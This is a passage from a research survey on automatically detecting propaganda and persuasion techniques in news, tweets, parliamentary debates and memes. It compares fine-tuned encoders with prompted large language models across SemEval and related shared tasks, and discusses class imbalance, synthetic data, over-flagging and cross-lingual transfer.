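In the table below, the training counts come from Li and Xiao (2020), *syrapropa at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, and are approximate, since they add up to about 4% more than the official total. The average lengths are from the 2019 corpus. The last two columns show results for ApplicaAI, the team of Jurkiewicz and colleagues. The first gives the share of spans in the development set that its span system missed completely, and the second gives its corrected F1 for naming techniques in the test set.

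| Technique | Training examples | Average length (characters) | Spans missed | F1 for naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 2,199 | 24 | 29% | 78 |
| Name calling | 1,105 | 26 | 33% | 76 |
| Repetition | 621 | 17 | 40% | 59 |
| Doubt | 496 | 123 | 51% | 56 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 493 | 45 | 39% | 37 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 321 | 94 | 25% | 47 |
| Flag-waving | 250 | 62 | 9% | 70 |
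| Causal oversimplification | 212 | 121 | 44% | 23 |
| Appeal to authority | 155 | 131 | 35% | 48 |
| Slogans | 138 | 25 | 30% | 59 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | 112 | 98 | 45% | 51 |
| Whataboutism, straw man or red herring | 109 | 64 to 121 | 48% | 28 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | 80 | 35 | 35% | 39 |
| Bandwagon or reductio ad Hitlerum | 77 | 95 to 100 | 80% | 8 |

Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) call doubt "the hardest class to recognize" and give 17.78 as the best F1 for it when several systems vote. In their results table, however, the winner scored 56 on doubt and all of the top 20 teams scored above 50, so 17.78 probably belongs to a different class.

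Lower-ranked systems beat the overall winner on some techniques. Hitachi's system scored 37 on causal oversimplification, compared with the winner's 23. PALI, which finished tenth, had the best score on the bandwagon class, 29. A developer who wants to detect a particular rare technique therefore can't choose a system by its overall score.

### Three reasons for low scores

Having few training examples clearly hurts detection. When Li and Xiao fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way, it scored zero on the three classes with the fewest examples. But the number of examples does not explain all the scores in the table. Exaggeration has almost twice as many examples as flag-waving but about half its F1, and causal oversimplification has almost twice as many as the black-and-white fallacy but less than half its F1.

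These differences may arise because some techniques have obvious verbal signs. Flag-waving often mentions a nation or its people, and Li and Xiao noticed that slogans often start with a hashtag or "we will". Straw men and causal oversimplification have no such sign. Piskorski and colleagues explain that to identify them, annotators have to compare the passage with what the opponent said earlier, or with causes the writer left out.

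Techniques like these often take up a whole clause or sentence, but length alone does not determine how well systems identify them. Appeals to authority have the longest spans on average, and the winner's F1 for them was 48.

Adding nearby text has not reliably improved detection. *Inno at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Grigorev and Ivanov, 2020) reports that expanding each span to the surrounding sentence or clause lowered F1 from 59.2 to 55.7. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Training Example Generators* (Alhindi, Muresan and Nakov, 2023) reports that adding the sentences before and after each passage raised macro F1 only from 36 to 37. These experiments don't show that context is useless, because the relevant context may not be nearby. For example, the opponent's real position, which is needed to recognize a straw man, may appear ten paragraphs earlier or nowhere in the article.

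Classifiers can do well on a technique that annotators often disagree about, such as doubt. In the 2023 annotation campaign, annotators who had marked nearly the same text disagreed about this label 43% of the time, yet Stefanovitch and Piskorski note that classifiers do well on it. They explain that annotators confuse doubt with other techniques because it often forms part of them. Classifiers can use the opening words as a sign of doubt, since Li and Xiao found that passages expressing it tend to start with a question word or a verb such as "is" or "can". Doubt also has nearly 500 training examples, and the final labels come from discussions that settled many of the disagreements.

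Conversely, annotators disagreed about appeal to fear only 9% of the time, but the winner's F1 for it was 47. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different corpora. Still, it suggests that clearer definitions won't help much where a classifier mainly lacks examples or context.

### Weights and sampling

The simplest remedy is to make mistakes on rare techniques more costly during training. For each example, a classifier normally has a loss of −log(p), where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. Li and Xiao multiplied this by a class weight:

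weight = total number of examples / number of examples of this technique

With their counts, a mistake on a bandwagon example costs about 29 times as much as an equally confident mistake on loaded language.

| Class, development set | F1 without weights | F1 with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon or reductio ad Hitlerum | 0 | 60 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | 0 | 20 |
| Whataboutism, straw man or red herring | 0 | 18 |
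| Causal oversimplification | 39 | 27 |
| Appeal to authority | 19 | 6 |
| All techniques (micro F1) | 58.0 | 55.5 |

The weights improved results for the rarest classes but worsened them for others that were only slightly more common. Li and Xiao therefore used the weighted model only for the three rarest classes and other models for the rest. Their F1 of 60 for the bandwagon class fell to 20 on the test set.

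Other teams found smaller effects. Class weights raised Grigorev and Ivanov's overall F1 from 59.2 to 60.1, and their system scored above zero on every class. Jurkiewicz and colleagues saw their average go from 71.9 to 71.8 with weights, which helped only when they combined several models. But overall F1 is a poor test of class weights, because the bandwagon class makes up only about 1% of the training examples and even a large improvement on it would barely change the overall score.

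Focal loss is an alternative to class weights. It multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label and γ is a number that the developer chooses. If γ is 2, an example with a p of 0.9 keeps only 1% of its loss, while one with a p of 0.1 keeps 81%. Training then concentrates on examples that are hard to classify. *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (2019) describes focal loss as a method for detecting objects in images, where most examples are background. None of the experiments on persuasion techniques described here measured its effect separately. It may be risky for this task, because a mislabelled example will stay hard to classify and focal loss will keep giving it extra weight.

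Developers can also change the mix of techniques in the training data. Undersampling removes examples of common techniques. Grigorev and Ivanov kept only 20% of the loaded language examples and half of the name calling examples, which removed more than a third of their training data. Overall F1 barely changed, from 59.2 to 59.3. This suggests that most of the removed loaded language examples had added little.

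Oversampling repeats rare examples, so it has much the same effect as a class weight. Tayyar Madabushi, Kochkina and Castelle (2020), in *Cost-Sensitive BERT for Generalisable Sentence Classification with Imbalanced Data*, tested it on the easier task of deciding whether a sentence contains any propaganda. Oversampling raised F1 from 58.0 to 62.8 on the development set, whose articles used noticeably different vocabulary from the training articles, but slightly lowered F1 on sentences held out from the training articles. It helped on unfamiliar material because it made the classifier more likely to flag a sentence. The experiment does not show whether oversampling would help a classifier tell eighteen techniques apart.

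### Merging and splitting classes

The SemEval-2020 organisers merged rare techniques, but this does not seem to have been enough, since the winner scored only 28 and 8 on the merged classes. The techniques in a merged class can have very different wording, so examples of one probably do little to help a classifier detect another.

Another option is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each technique. Developers can then set a different threshold for each technique and give a span several labels, but the classifier for a rare technique still has the same few positive examples. The SemEval team Solomon used such classifiers for the rare classes and still scored 5 on the bandwagon class and 0 on the whataboutism class.

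### Writing more examples

Augmentation creates new examples by altering existing ones. *Team DoNotDistribute at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) describes adding about 3,000 examples to the twelve smaller classes by replacing words with synonyms and swapping names. The team reported a 5% improvement, but its final F1 for the bandwagon class was only 5. Changing words can also remove the technique from an example. In the sentence-level experiments of Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, inserting synonyms made almost no difference on the development set, and randomly dropping words lowered F1 from 58.0 to 54.5.

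Language models can write new examples of rare techniques. Alhindi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for examples of the less common fallacies, up to 100 for each fallacy in each dataset. They then trained a smaller model, T5, on both real and synthetic examples and tested it on real ones. On the propaganda corpus, macro F1 rose from 36 to 52.

| Technique | F1, real examples only | F1, with synthetic examples |
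|---|---|---|
| Whataboutism | 0 | 63 |
| Red herring | 0 | 29 |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | 17 | 40 |
| Straw man | 0 | 0 |

This is a large gain, but the researchers warn that some classes had only two to five test examples. Part of the gain may also have come from more training data overall, since F1 for loaded language rose from 79 to 83 even though the synthetic data contained no examples of that technique.

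GPT-3.5 produced the most useful examples when the prompt contained one real example. When the prompt contained five, its examples were closer to the originals and helped less. One of its appeals to authority begins "As a dog groomer, I can tell you that the earth is flat." A classifier trained on such obvious cases may miss a subtle appeal to an expert's reputation. The method improved macro F1 much more on a dataset of fallacies from educational websites, from 45 to 76, perhaps because textbook fallacies are closer to what a language model writes.

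Too much synthetic data can make a classifier worse. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (2026) tested a similar method for detecting toxic messages in game chat, using a language model to paraphrase examples of the rarer kinds. The classifier performed best when paraphrases made up 5% of its training data. At 7% to 10%, it began to learn patterns peculiar to the paraphrases.

Researchers have also used language models to create examples of techniques in context. *PropaInsight* had GPT-4 insert randomly chosen techniques into neutral summaries of news events, producing 1,090 articles. Choosing techniques at random can provide many more examples of rare ones than real news would.

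Synthetic examples are less useful for testing. *In-context learning for the classification of manipulation techniques in phishing emails* (2025) lists 19 techniques with no real examples, so a language model wrote up to five emails for each. These emails could serve as examples in a prompt, but without real cases, no one can measure how many of them the detector would miss.

### What a monitor should publish

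Anyone who monitors an assistant for persuasion techniques should publish results for each technique, with the number of test examples, flags and correct flags. Readers can't tell from an overall score whether the monitor can find a false dilemma or a straw man.

Each result also needs a confidence interval, because some classes have very few examples. The SemEval-2020 development set had only five examples of the bandwagon class. ApplicaAI's F1 for that class was 80, meaning it identified four correctly, missed one and raised one false alarm. Its F1 on the test set was 8.

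A standard way to calculate an interval for recall is the Wilson formula, where r is the measured recall, n is the number of true examples, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct, out of all true examples | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 260 of 325 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 43% |

Even a detector that misses all five examples could have a true recall of about 40%. The same formula works for precision if n is the number of flags. For F1, developers can repeatedly draw random sets of test conversations, with replacement, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. This method fails when the detector has found none of the examples, because every draw then gives an F1 of zero, so developers still need to report the raw counts.

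Measuring recall precisely for rare techniques takes a lot of annotation. Measuring a recall of about 50% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 96 true examples. If straw men were as rare as in the 2019 corpus, annotators would have to label about 2,900 articles to find that many, which would take around 2,500 hours at their 2019 pace. A monitor's developers may reasonably decide not to do this, but they should then list the technique as untested.

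## Do large language models detect techniques better?

Large language models are not clearly better than fine-tuned encoders in published tests. The best prompted models are about as accurate as encoders at listing the techniques in an article, and they need no labelled examples. But these prompted models also flag a lot of text that annotators left unmarked. Every kind of model scores low when it has to mark each span and name its technique.

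### The early GPT studies

The first studies seem to contradict each other. *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection* (2023) found GPT-4 comparable to the best existing systems. But *When Agents Persuade* cites three studies from 2024 that found language models performed much worse than encoders. The three are *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024), a paper by Szwoch and colleagues, and one by Hasanain and colleagues.

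Jose and Greenstadt tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on six common techniques from the 2019 news corpus. Their prompts included ones that gave an example, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or had the model write down relevant knowledge first. The table shows F1 for two older systems and for GPT-4 with the relevant-knowledge prompt, which was one of the best versions.

| Technique | GPT-4 | 2019 multi-granularity network | ApplicaAI, 2020 |
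|---|---|---|---|
| Name calling | 0.31 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Loaded language | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Doubt | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Flag-waving | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Macro F1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

The scores for GPT-4 and ApplicaAI almost certainly come from different tasks, so the large gap between them is not a like-for-like comparison. ApplicaAI's F1 for finding spans was about 0.50, so its score of 0.67 is probably for naming the techniques in spans it was given.

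The 2019 network is a fairer comparison because it also had to find the spans. GPT-4's small lead over it comes entirely from name calling, where the network scored zero, an odd result for such a common technique. Without name calling, the network averages 0.17 and GPT-4 0.14. So in 2024, a prompted GPT-4 performed about as well as a five-year-old system built on BERT.

### Listing the techniques in an article

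Creanga and colleagues compared 17 large language models, one of them fine-tuned, with two fine-tuned encoders on the SemEval-2020 corpus. The best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an F1 of 63.62, with a precision of 53.75 and a recall of 77.93. The best encoder, DeBERTa V3, had an F1 of 63.18. A developer with a few hundred labelled articles could get about the same F1 from a much smaller model.

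Neither score can be compared with the 2020 winner's 62, although the researchers present both as new records. The winner had to name the technique in each marked snippet, while these models had to list the techniques that occur anywhere in an article. The models' task is easier in that a model that notices only one of twenty loaded phrases in an article still gets loaded language right, but it is also harder because the snippets aren't marked.

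The paper also calls 63.62 a macro F1, but it is the harmonic mean of the pooled precision and recall. Gemini's F1 scores for the 14 techniques average about 0.52 and range from 0.18 for the bandwagon class to 0.94 for loaded language.

A program that listed all 14 techniques for every article would have an F1 of 51, and with the plain prompt, eight of the 17 language models scored lower than that. This baseline can be calculated from the published results. The recall figures are all fractions of 358, so the articles used to test the models must contain 358 correct pairs of article and technique. GPT-4o's false-positive rate of 38% implies about 1,050 yes-or-no decisions, or 14 for each of 75 articles. Listing every technique would therefore give a recall of 100% and a precision of 358/1,050, or 34%. The 2020 development set has 75 articles, whereas the winner's score comes from the 90 articles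 in the test set.

Newer models generally did better. F1 rose from 37 for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 43 for GPT-3.5 to 61 for GPT-4.1. The newest models in the comparison are from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well score higher.

Asking models to explain each technique mostly made them less accurate. Creanga and colleagues tested 16 models with and without this request. When asked to explain, 11 models had higher recall, but 14 had lower precision and 11 had lower F1.

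| Model | Precision / recall, plain prompt | Precision / recall, with explanations | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 / 78 | 51 / 78 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 50 / 73 | 44 / 80 | −2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 / 71 | 37 / 95 | −8.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53 / 51 | 52 / 59 | +3.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64 / 41 | 56 / 46 | +0.2 |

The researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, but they prompt the model to name the technique before explaining it, so the explanation cannot influence which technique the model names.

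### Reasoning before the label

Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, reversed the order. Their system, ReCoT, has a language model write out its reasoning before it marks any spans. It improves that reasoning in four steps:

1. The model writes reasoning and marks spans for every training article.
2. For each article, the model tries again with reasoning from two other articles as examples.
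3. The program keeps the new version only if its spans match the human labels better, and it reuses successful reasoning more often. It repeats this for 25 rounds.
4. For a new article, the prompt includes a few examples from the final collection.

The team tested ReCoT on the 2020 corpus and on 1,266 Indian news articles in which annotators had marked 3,922 spans. They also fine-tuned the same model, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2, and ran two encoder systems from the 2020 competition. They scored the results with a text-match score, which compares the wording of each flag with that of the most similar gold span, and the SemEval score, which uses the older partial-credit method. All figures below are averages over techniques.

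| Program | Indian news, text match | Indian news, SemEval | 2020 corpus, text match | 2020 corpus, SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi | 0.180 | 0.161 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| aschern | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.089 |
| Mistral, one example | 0.318 | 0.244 | 0.200 | 0.159 |
| Mistral with ReCoT, three examples | 0.364 | 0.277 | 0.155 | 0.093 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.412 | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.127 |

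The language models beat the encoders in nearly every column, which is the best evidence so far that they are better at the full task. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the encoders in this comparison may not have performed as well as such systems can. Weighted by how common each technique is, Hitachi's SemEval score on the 2020 corpus was 0.143 and the fine-tuned Mistral's was 0.195. The 2019 network had a pooled F1 of 0.226 on an earlier version of that corpus, though the test articles and technique lists were different.

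How much fine-tuning helps also depends on the scoring method. Afroz and colleagues call the fine-tuned model an upper bound, but on the SemEval score it does worse than the same model with one example in its prompt.

ReCoT helped on Indian news but not on the 2020 corpus, where Mistral reached a text-match score of 0.187 with no examples. The researchers attribute this to the examples' topics. The Indian articles cover only two events, so an example usually shares the new article's topic, while the 2020 articles cover many. But when the researchers used reasoning developed on Indian news for the 2020 articles, scores rose to between 0.185 and 0.224 even though every example was off topic, so topic can't be the whole explanation.

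The reasoning did become easier to follow. Nine experts, who did not know which version they were reading, rated none of the initial explanations as good at sticking to the definition of the right technique, but gave that rating to 83% of the explanations produced after 25 rounds. However, the program had kept those explanations because they led to spans that matched the human labels, and it has no such labels for a new article. A flag can also be wrong even when its explanation is clear. ReCoT flagged "unlawful" and "not legally correct" in a passage that annotators had left unmarked, and missed a sentence that mocked a government promise as "just a lollipop".

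*ProBel* fine-tunes one model to detect propaganda, name techniques, mark spans and write explanations. Training on all these tasks together, in both Arabic and English, gave the most balanced results.

### How much do prompted models over-flag?

Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Council of LLMs*, measured how often models flag single sentences that contain no technique. They gave each model the definitions and tested it on 200 sentences from the news corpus and 200 from journalists' posts on X, half of which contained a technique. On news, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the sentences with a technique but also flagged 42% of those without one. o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, caught 96% and wrongly flagged 55%. The open model Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged the fewest, 39%.

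Sentences without a technique are much more common in ordinary news. If 24% of sentences contained a technique, as in the 2019 test set, only about 41% of the sentences GPT-4.1 flags would contain one, and its F1 would be about 56. The best sentence classifier of 2019, built on BERT, scored 61.

Loaded language was the most common label on the false alarms, followed by name calling and doubt for the GPT models. False alarms matter for studies that use a prompted model to measure persuasion by assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a precision of 54% on news articles, and the same model labelled nearly every reply in *Spontaneous Persuasion* with at least one technique.

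GPT-4o flagged 45% of the clean news sentences on its own, and 57% when it saw the labels and reasons that three GPT models had given. Sharma and colleagues note, though, that Hasanain and colleagues had earlier got good results with a language model as consolidator, the role of settling differences between annotators.

Showing GPT-4o the labels from two human annotators helped more, raising its F1 on the X posts from 0.76 to 0.84. But those two annotators and a human consolidator also produced the gold labels, so the input already contained much of the answer. Even with the annotators' labels, the reasoning model QwQ-32B flagged 57% of the clean posts.

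Fine-tuning can reduce over-flagging. In tests by Creanga and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 raised its precision from 60 to 72, the highest of any model, and its recall from 33 to 45. Training on human labels teaches a model how much evidence the annotators required before labeling a technique, whether or not that standard was right.

### Model errors or missed instances?

Jose and Greenstadt suggest that some false alarms may be real techniques that the annotators missed. Sharma and colleagues found examples that support this and others that do not. GPT reasonably labelled the question "What could possibly go wrong at Norwich?" as doubt. Its appeal to authority label was less justified for a sentence that merely described someone as a firearms expert. It also labelled a notice about free updates as loaded language because the publication's name, Freedom Outpost, contains the word "freedom".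 The researchers do not report how many false alarms were of each kind.

The first-stage labels of the 2019 corpus allow a rough estimate of what the annotators missed. Only one annotator had noticed about 79% of the final instances, and both had noticed the other 21%. If each annotator independently finds a share *p* of the true instances, then:

- both find *p*²
- exactly one finds 2*p*(1 − *p*)
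- neither finds (1 − *p*)²

A split of 79 to 21 gives a *p* of about 0.35, so the two annotators together would miss roughly four in ten cases. The true figure could be lower if one was much more thorough than the other, or higher if both tended to miss the same subtle cases.

That is a lot of missing labels, but probably not enough to account for all of the models' extra flags. If all of GPT-4.1's extra flags were right, about 56% of news sentences would contain a technique instead of 24%, and the annotators would have missed more than half of those sentences.

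A blind review could settle the question. Researchers would mix three kinds of passage: model flags that match no gold label, gold spans, and passages that neither the model nor the gold labels marked. Trained annotators would then judge each passage without knowing its source or seeing the model's explanation, which might sway them towards agreeing. The unmarked passages would show how readily the annotators accept that a passage contains a technique.

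If 41 of a model's 100 flags match gold labels and the reviewers accept 20 of the other 59, its precision would rise from 41% to 61%. The 2020 test articles would be a good place to start because Da San Martino and colleagues had at least three additional experts review them, so their labels should have fewer omissions.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

The news corpora have been public for years, so a language model may have been trained on the articles, or even the labels. Creanga and colleagues acknowledge that this contamination could inflate scores but did not test for it.

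Results on newer data give no sign that memorization of the test data has a large effect. Sharma and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, before the corpus of posts from X appeared in 2025. Its F1 was 0.76 on those posts and 0.73 on the older news. Mistral, prompted without examples, also did better on the newly labelled Indian articles than on the 2020 corpus. These comparisons are loose because some texts are easier than others. The low span scores are stronger evidence, since a model that had memorized the annotation files would score far above 0.2.

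Contamination is harder to rule out when the task is to list an article's techniques, because even a vague memory of the article or its outlet could help. Researchers could check for it by labeling articles published after a model's training data ends and comparing the model's scores on them with its scores on older articles from the same outlets. Testing fine-tuned encoders from before 2020 on both sets would show whether the new articles are harder.

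## Do the methods carry over to other languages and to memes?

Detectors carry over to new languages and to memes, but the loss of accuracy varies widely. In a 2023 competition on news articles, the best system averaged a micro F1 of 0.45 in languages it had trained on and 0.37 in languages it had not. In a 2024 competition on memes, the system that scored best on English meme text scored 38% to 52% lower in three unseen languages.

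### News in nine languages

For SemEval-2023 Task 3, Piskorski and colleagues collected 2,049 news articles on subjects such as COVID-19, migration and the war in Ukraine. Teams received labelled articles in six languages, and learned only in the final phase that the test would also cover Spanish, Greek and Georgian. Their programs had to list which of the 23 techniques each paragraph contained, but did not have to mark the spans.

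| Language | Training articles | Best micro F1 | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 227 | 0.550 | 0.282 |
| German | 132 | 0.513 | 0.272 |
| French | 158 | 0.469 | 0.324 |
| Polish | 145 | 0.430 | 0.246 |
| Russian | 143 | 0.387 | 0.227 |
| English | 446 | 0.376 | 0.197 |
| Georgian | 0 | 0.457 | 0.339 |
| Spanish | 0 | 0.381 | 0.244 |
| Greek | 0 | 0.267 | 0.171 |

The two scores in each row of the table may come from different systems. Macro F1 never exceeds 0.34, so even the best systems handled rare techniques badly in every language.

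Scores on Georgian are surprisingly high for a language without training examples, but its test set has only 29 articles and 218 labelled spans. Three techniques never occur in it and nine others occur fewer than five times, so a few lucky guesses could change the macro F1 a lot.

English has the most training articles and one of the lowest scores. Piskorski and colleagues took English texts from the older corpus of Da San Martino and colleagues and adapted the labels. The English training and development sets together contain 536 articles, the same number as the SemEval-2020 corpus, so the 54 test articles are almost certainly new. They are shorter than the training articles but average 32.9 labelled spans, compared with 16.1. Either the newer articles contain more persuasion or the newer annotators marked more of it. A detector can apparently lose accuracy even when the language and genre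 stay the same.

Annotators also seem to have distinguished between techniques differently in different languages. The German articles have 2,818 instances of name calling and 604 of loaded language, while the French ones have 903 and 2,533. Topics and vocabulary may explain some of the difference, but an insulting phrase often fits both definitions. A program trained on both languages learns from conflicting examples, and those examples don't show how annotators chose between the two labels in a language outside the training data.

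### One model with two thresholds

The most successful team, from the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Slovakia, ranked first in six of the nine languages. The team fine-tuned a single encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, on all six training languages at once (Hromadka, Smolen and colleagues, 2023, *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*). XLM-RoBERTa had already been trained on ordinary text in many languages, so Italian examples of a technique can help it recognise the same technique in Greek.

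The program estimates the probability that each paragraph uses each of the 23 techniques, and lists the techniques that reach a threshold. This threshold works much like the minimum score in the browser tool. On the development set, lowering it to 0.29 raised micro F1 from 0.451 to 0.487 and macro F1 from 0.224 to 0.275.

The team had no examples from the unseen languages to tune a threshold on, so it simulated the problem:

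1. Choose two of the six training languages at random and set them aside.
2. Train the model on the other four.
3. Find the threshold that works best on the two languages set aside.

The best confidence threshold was 0.25 for languages left out of the training data and 0.29 for languages in it. Hromadka and colleagues explain that the model is less confident about a language it has no labelled examples of, so a threshold tuned on familiar languages makes it miss too many techniques. For the final model, they used 0.28 for unseen languages (an appendix gives 0.26) and 0.30 for the others. These thresholds are slightly higher than in the experiments because the final model was trained on more data.

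The team could also have tuned a separate threshold for each language and technique, but feared that this would overfit the available data. Not doing so hurt its results in English, which did best at a threshold of 0.225 and was the language in which the team ranked lowest.

Another approach is to translate everything into English and use an English encoder. In the team's tests this reached a micro F1 of 0.458, compared with 0.487 for the multilingual model. Translation can change the emotional charge of a word, which matters a great deal for loaded language. Both models did worse on languages left out of training. The English encoder's score fell less, as expected given that it receives all text in English, but the drop was still clear. The researchers suggest that techniques may look slightly different from one language to another. Differences between teams of annotators could also lower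 the scores.

In the official results, KInIT's average micro F1 fell about 17%, from 0.446 for the six training languages to 0.368 for the three unseen ones. The SheffieldVeraAI team's score fell 42%, from 0.403 to 0.233, so the loss depends heavily on the system. It also depends on the articles, because F1 tends to be lower when there are fewer labelled spans to find. The Greek test set has only 0.7 spans per paragraph, while the Italian one has 4.0.

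### Arabic tweets and the limits of borrowed examples

*Overview of the WANLP 2022 Shared Task on Propaganda Detection in Arabic* (Alam, Mubarak and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition on 930 tweets from news organisations, 504 of them for training. The winning system, built on the Arabic encoder AraBERT, had a micro F1 of 0.649 for listing the techniques in a tweet. This was higher than any score in the nine-language competition, but the system's macro F1 was only 0.185.

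The labels are distributed even more unevenly than in the news corpora. Loaded language accounts for half the labels in the test set, and name calling for another quarter. Two teams reached a micro F1 of 0.602 with a macro F1 of 0.068, about what a program would score by finding only those two techniques.

Only three teams tried to mark the spans as well. The best team scored an F1 of 0.396 and combined AraBERT with BIO tags and a conditional random field, the same design that had worked for English news.

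The team that came second in both tasks tried to make up for the shortage of Arabic examples with a much larger English corpus. Mittal and Nakov (2022), in *IITD at the WANLP 2022 Shared Task*, report that it did not help, either in the original or translated into Arabic. The English texts were news articles and the Arabic ones were tweets, so the difference in genre may have mattered as much as the difference in language.

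Later Arabic competitions were broader. ArAIEval 2023 included both tweets and news, and *Legend at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2023) reports that one team scored a micro F1 of 0.64 on the first subtask. The 2024 edition had 23 techniques and a separate task on memes. According to *MemeMind at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2024), the text task had 6,997 snippets for training, 921 for validation and 1,046 for testing. The training set was about 14 times the size of the 2022 one.

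### Parliaments and Telegram channels

CheckThat! 2024, a competition on finding the spans of text that use persuasion techniques, extended the nine-language project with new articles in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Portuguese and Slovene. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) used a test set of parliamentary debates in Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish and Slovene, together with Russian texts that the paper describes both as social media posts and as news. It added false equivalence and appeal to pity to the 2023 list, making 25 techniques.

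Teams first decided whether each paragraph contained any technique, then named the techniques. The table's fourth column gives the F1 score, calculated from the published counts, of a program that flags every paragraph.

| Language | Test paragraphs | Share with a technique | F1 for flagging all | Best F1, any technique | Best micro F1, naming | Best macro F1, naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
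| Bulgarian | 1,361 | 54% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Croatian | 74 | 46% | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Polish | 729 | 63% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Russian | 590 | 75% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Slovene | 487 | 32% | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Piskorski and colleagues call the yes-or-no task relatively simple because scores were around 0.9. That is fair for Slovene, where flagging everything would score 0.49, but for Russian the best system beat that strategy by only about 0.01.

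Croatian has the highest scores even though it had no training data. Russian had training data but the lowest scores for naming techniques, and the organisers conclude that systems do not transfer well from parliamentary debates to other texts. A change of genre may therefore lower scores more than a change to a closely related language. The evidence is weak, because the Croatian test set has only 34 paragraphs with a technique, and Slovene scored almost as low as Russian although it had both training data and debates.

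The best system for naming techniques used no training data. Jose and Greenstadt (2025), in *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates*, prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, to reason before answering. They split the techniques between two prompts so the model would not have to apply all 25 definitions at once. Their system had the highest macro F1 in four of the five languages, but on the yes-or-no task it came last or next to last in every language. A prompted model can work from a definition, which helps with techniques that have few examples, but without fine-tuning it does not learn the annotators' standard for flagging a paragraph.

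More training data from the target genre gives better results. *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) used 9,557 posts in Ukrainian and Russian from Ukrainian Telegram channels, 3,822 of them for training. Media experts labelled the posts with ten techniques, the rarest of which appears in 345 posts. The best macro F1 for naming techniques was 0.494, well above any in the Slavic or nine-language competitions, although choosing among ten techniques is also easier than choosing among 25. The best F1 for marking manipulative text without naming the technique was 0.641.

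The winning team fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with 27 billion parameters. For the span task, the team changed the model so that each word's representation could use later words as well as earlier ones, as in an encoder. Systems based on the much smaller XLM-RoBERTa scored only about four points lower in each task.

As with news outlets, these scores probably overstate accuracy on new sources, because Kyslyi and colleagues did not separate the training and test posts by channel or date.

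Their list of techniques was also made for its setting. Journalists, editors and media analysts discussed which rhetorical patterns counted as manipulation and which might be acceptable in wartime. The list includes cherry picking, which the news lists leave out. Anyone who labels a new kind of text has to make similar choices, which a program trained on an older list can't make.

### What images add to memes

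In these competitions, a meme is a photograph with a short text on top. In *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) collected 950 English memes from Facebook groups on subjects such as politics and vaccines. Annotators first labelled the text alone and then the whole meme. Two of the 22 techniques on the list, appeal to strong emotions and transfer, apply only to images. Transfer was also one of Miller's seven devices.

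| Technique | Memes, text alone | Memes, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Smears | 263 | 602 |
| Loaded language | 489 | 492 |
| Name calling | 300 | 347 |
| Doubt | 84 | 111 |
| Glittering generalities | 44 | 112 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 57 | 91 |
| Transfer | not used | 95 |
| Appeal to strong emotions | not used | 90 |
| All 22 techniques | 1,642 | 2,488 |

Labeling memes with their images as well as their text added 846 labels, an increase of 52%. Smears, which are attacks on someone's reputation, account for 339 of these. The count for loaded language barely changed because that technique depends on word choice. One meme about Donald Trump's impeachment exaggerates in its text but appeals to fear through its picture of a threatened civil war, so a program that reads only the text cannot detect the appeal to fear.

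The best micro F1 was 0.593 for the text and 0.581 for the whole meme. We can't tell from these scores how much images help, because the two tasks use different labels. The text winner, MinD, fine-tuned five encoders on the SemEval-2020 news articles before training them on memes. The winner on whole memes, Alpha, combined text encoders with networks that extract features from the image. Marking the spans in the text was harder, with a best F1 of 0.482.

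### Partial credit for the right family

Three years later, *SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Dimitrov, Alam and colleagues, 2024) increased the English collection to 10,000 memes and added test memes in Bulgarian, Macedonian and Arabic. It also arranged the 22 techniques in a hierarchy. The top level consists of ethos, pathos and logos, the traditional names for appeals to character, emotion and reason. Logos divides into justification and reasoning, and reasoning divides into distraction and simplification.

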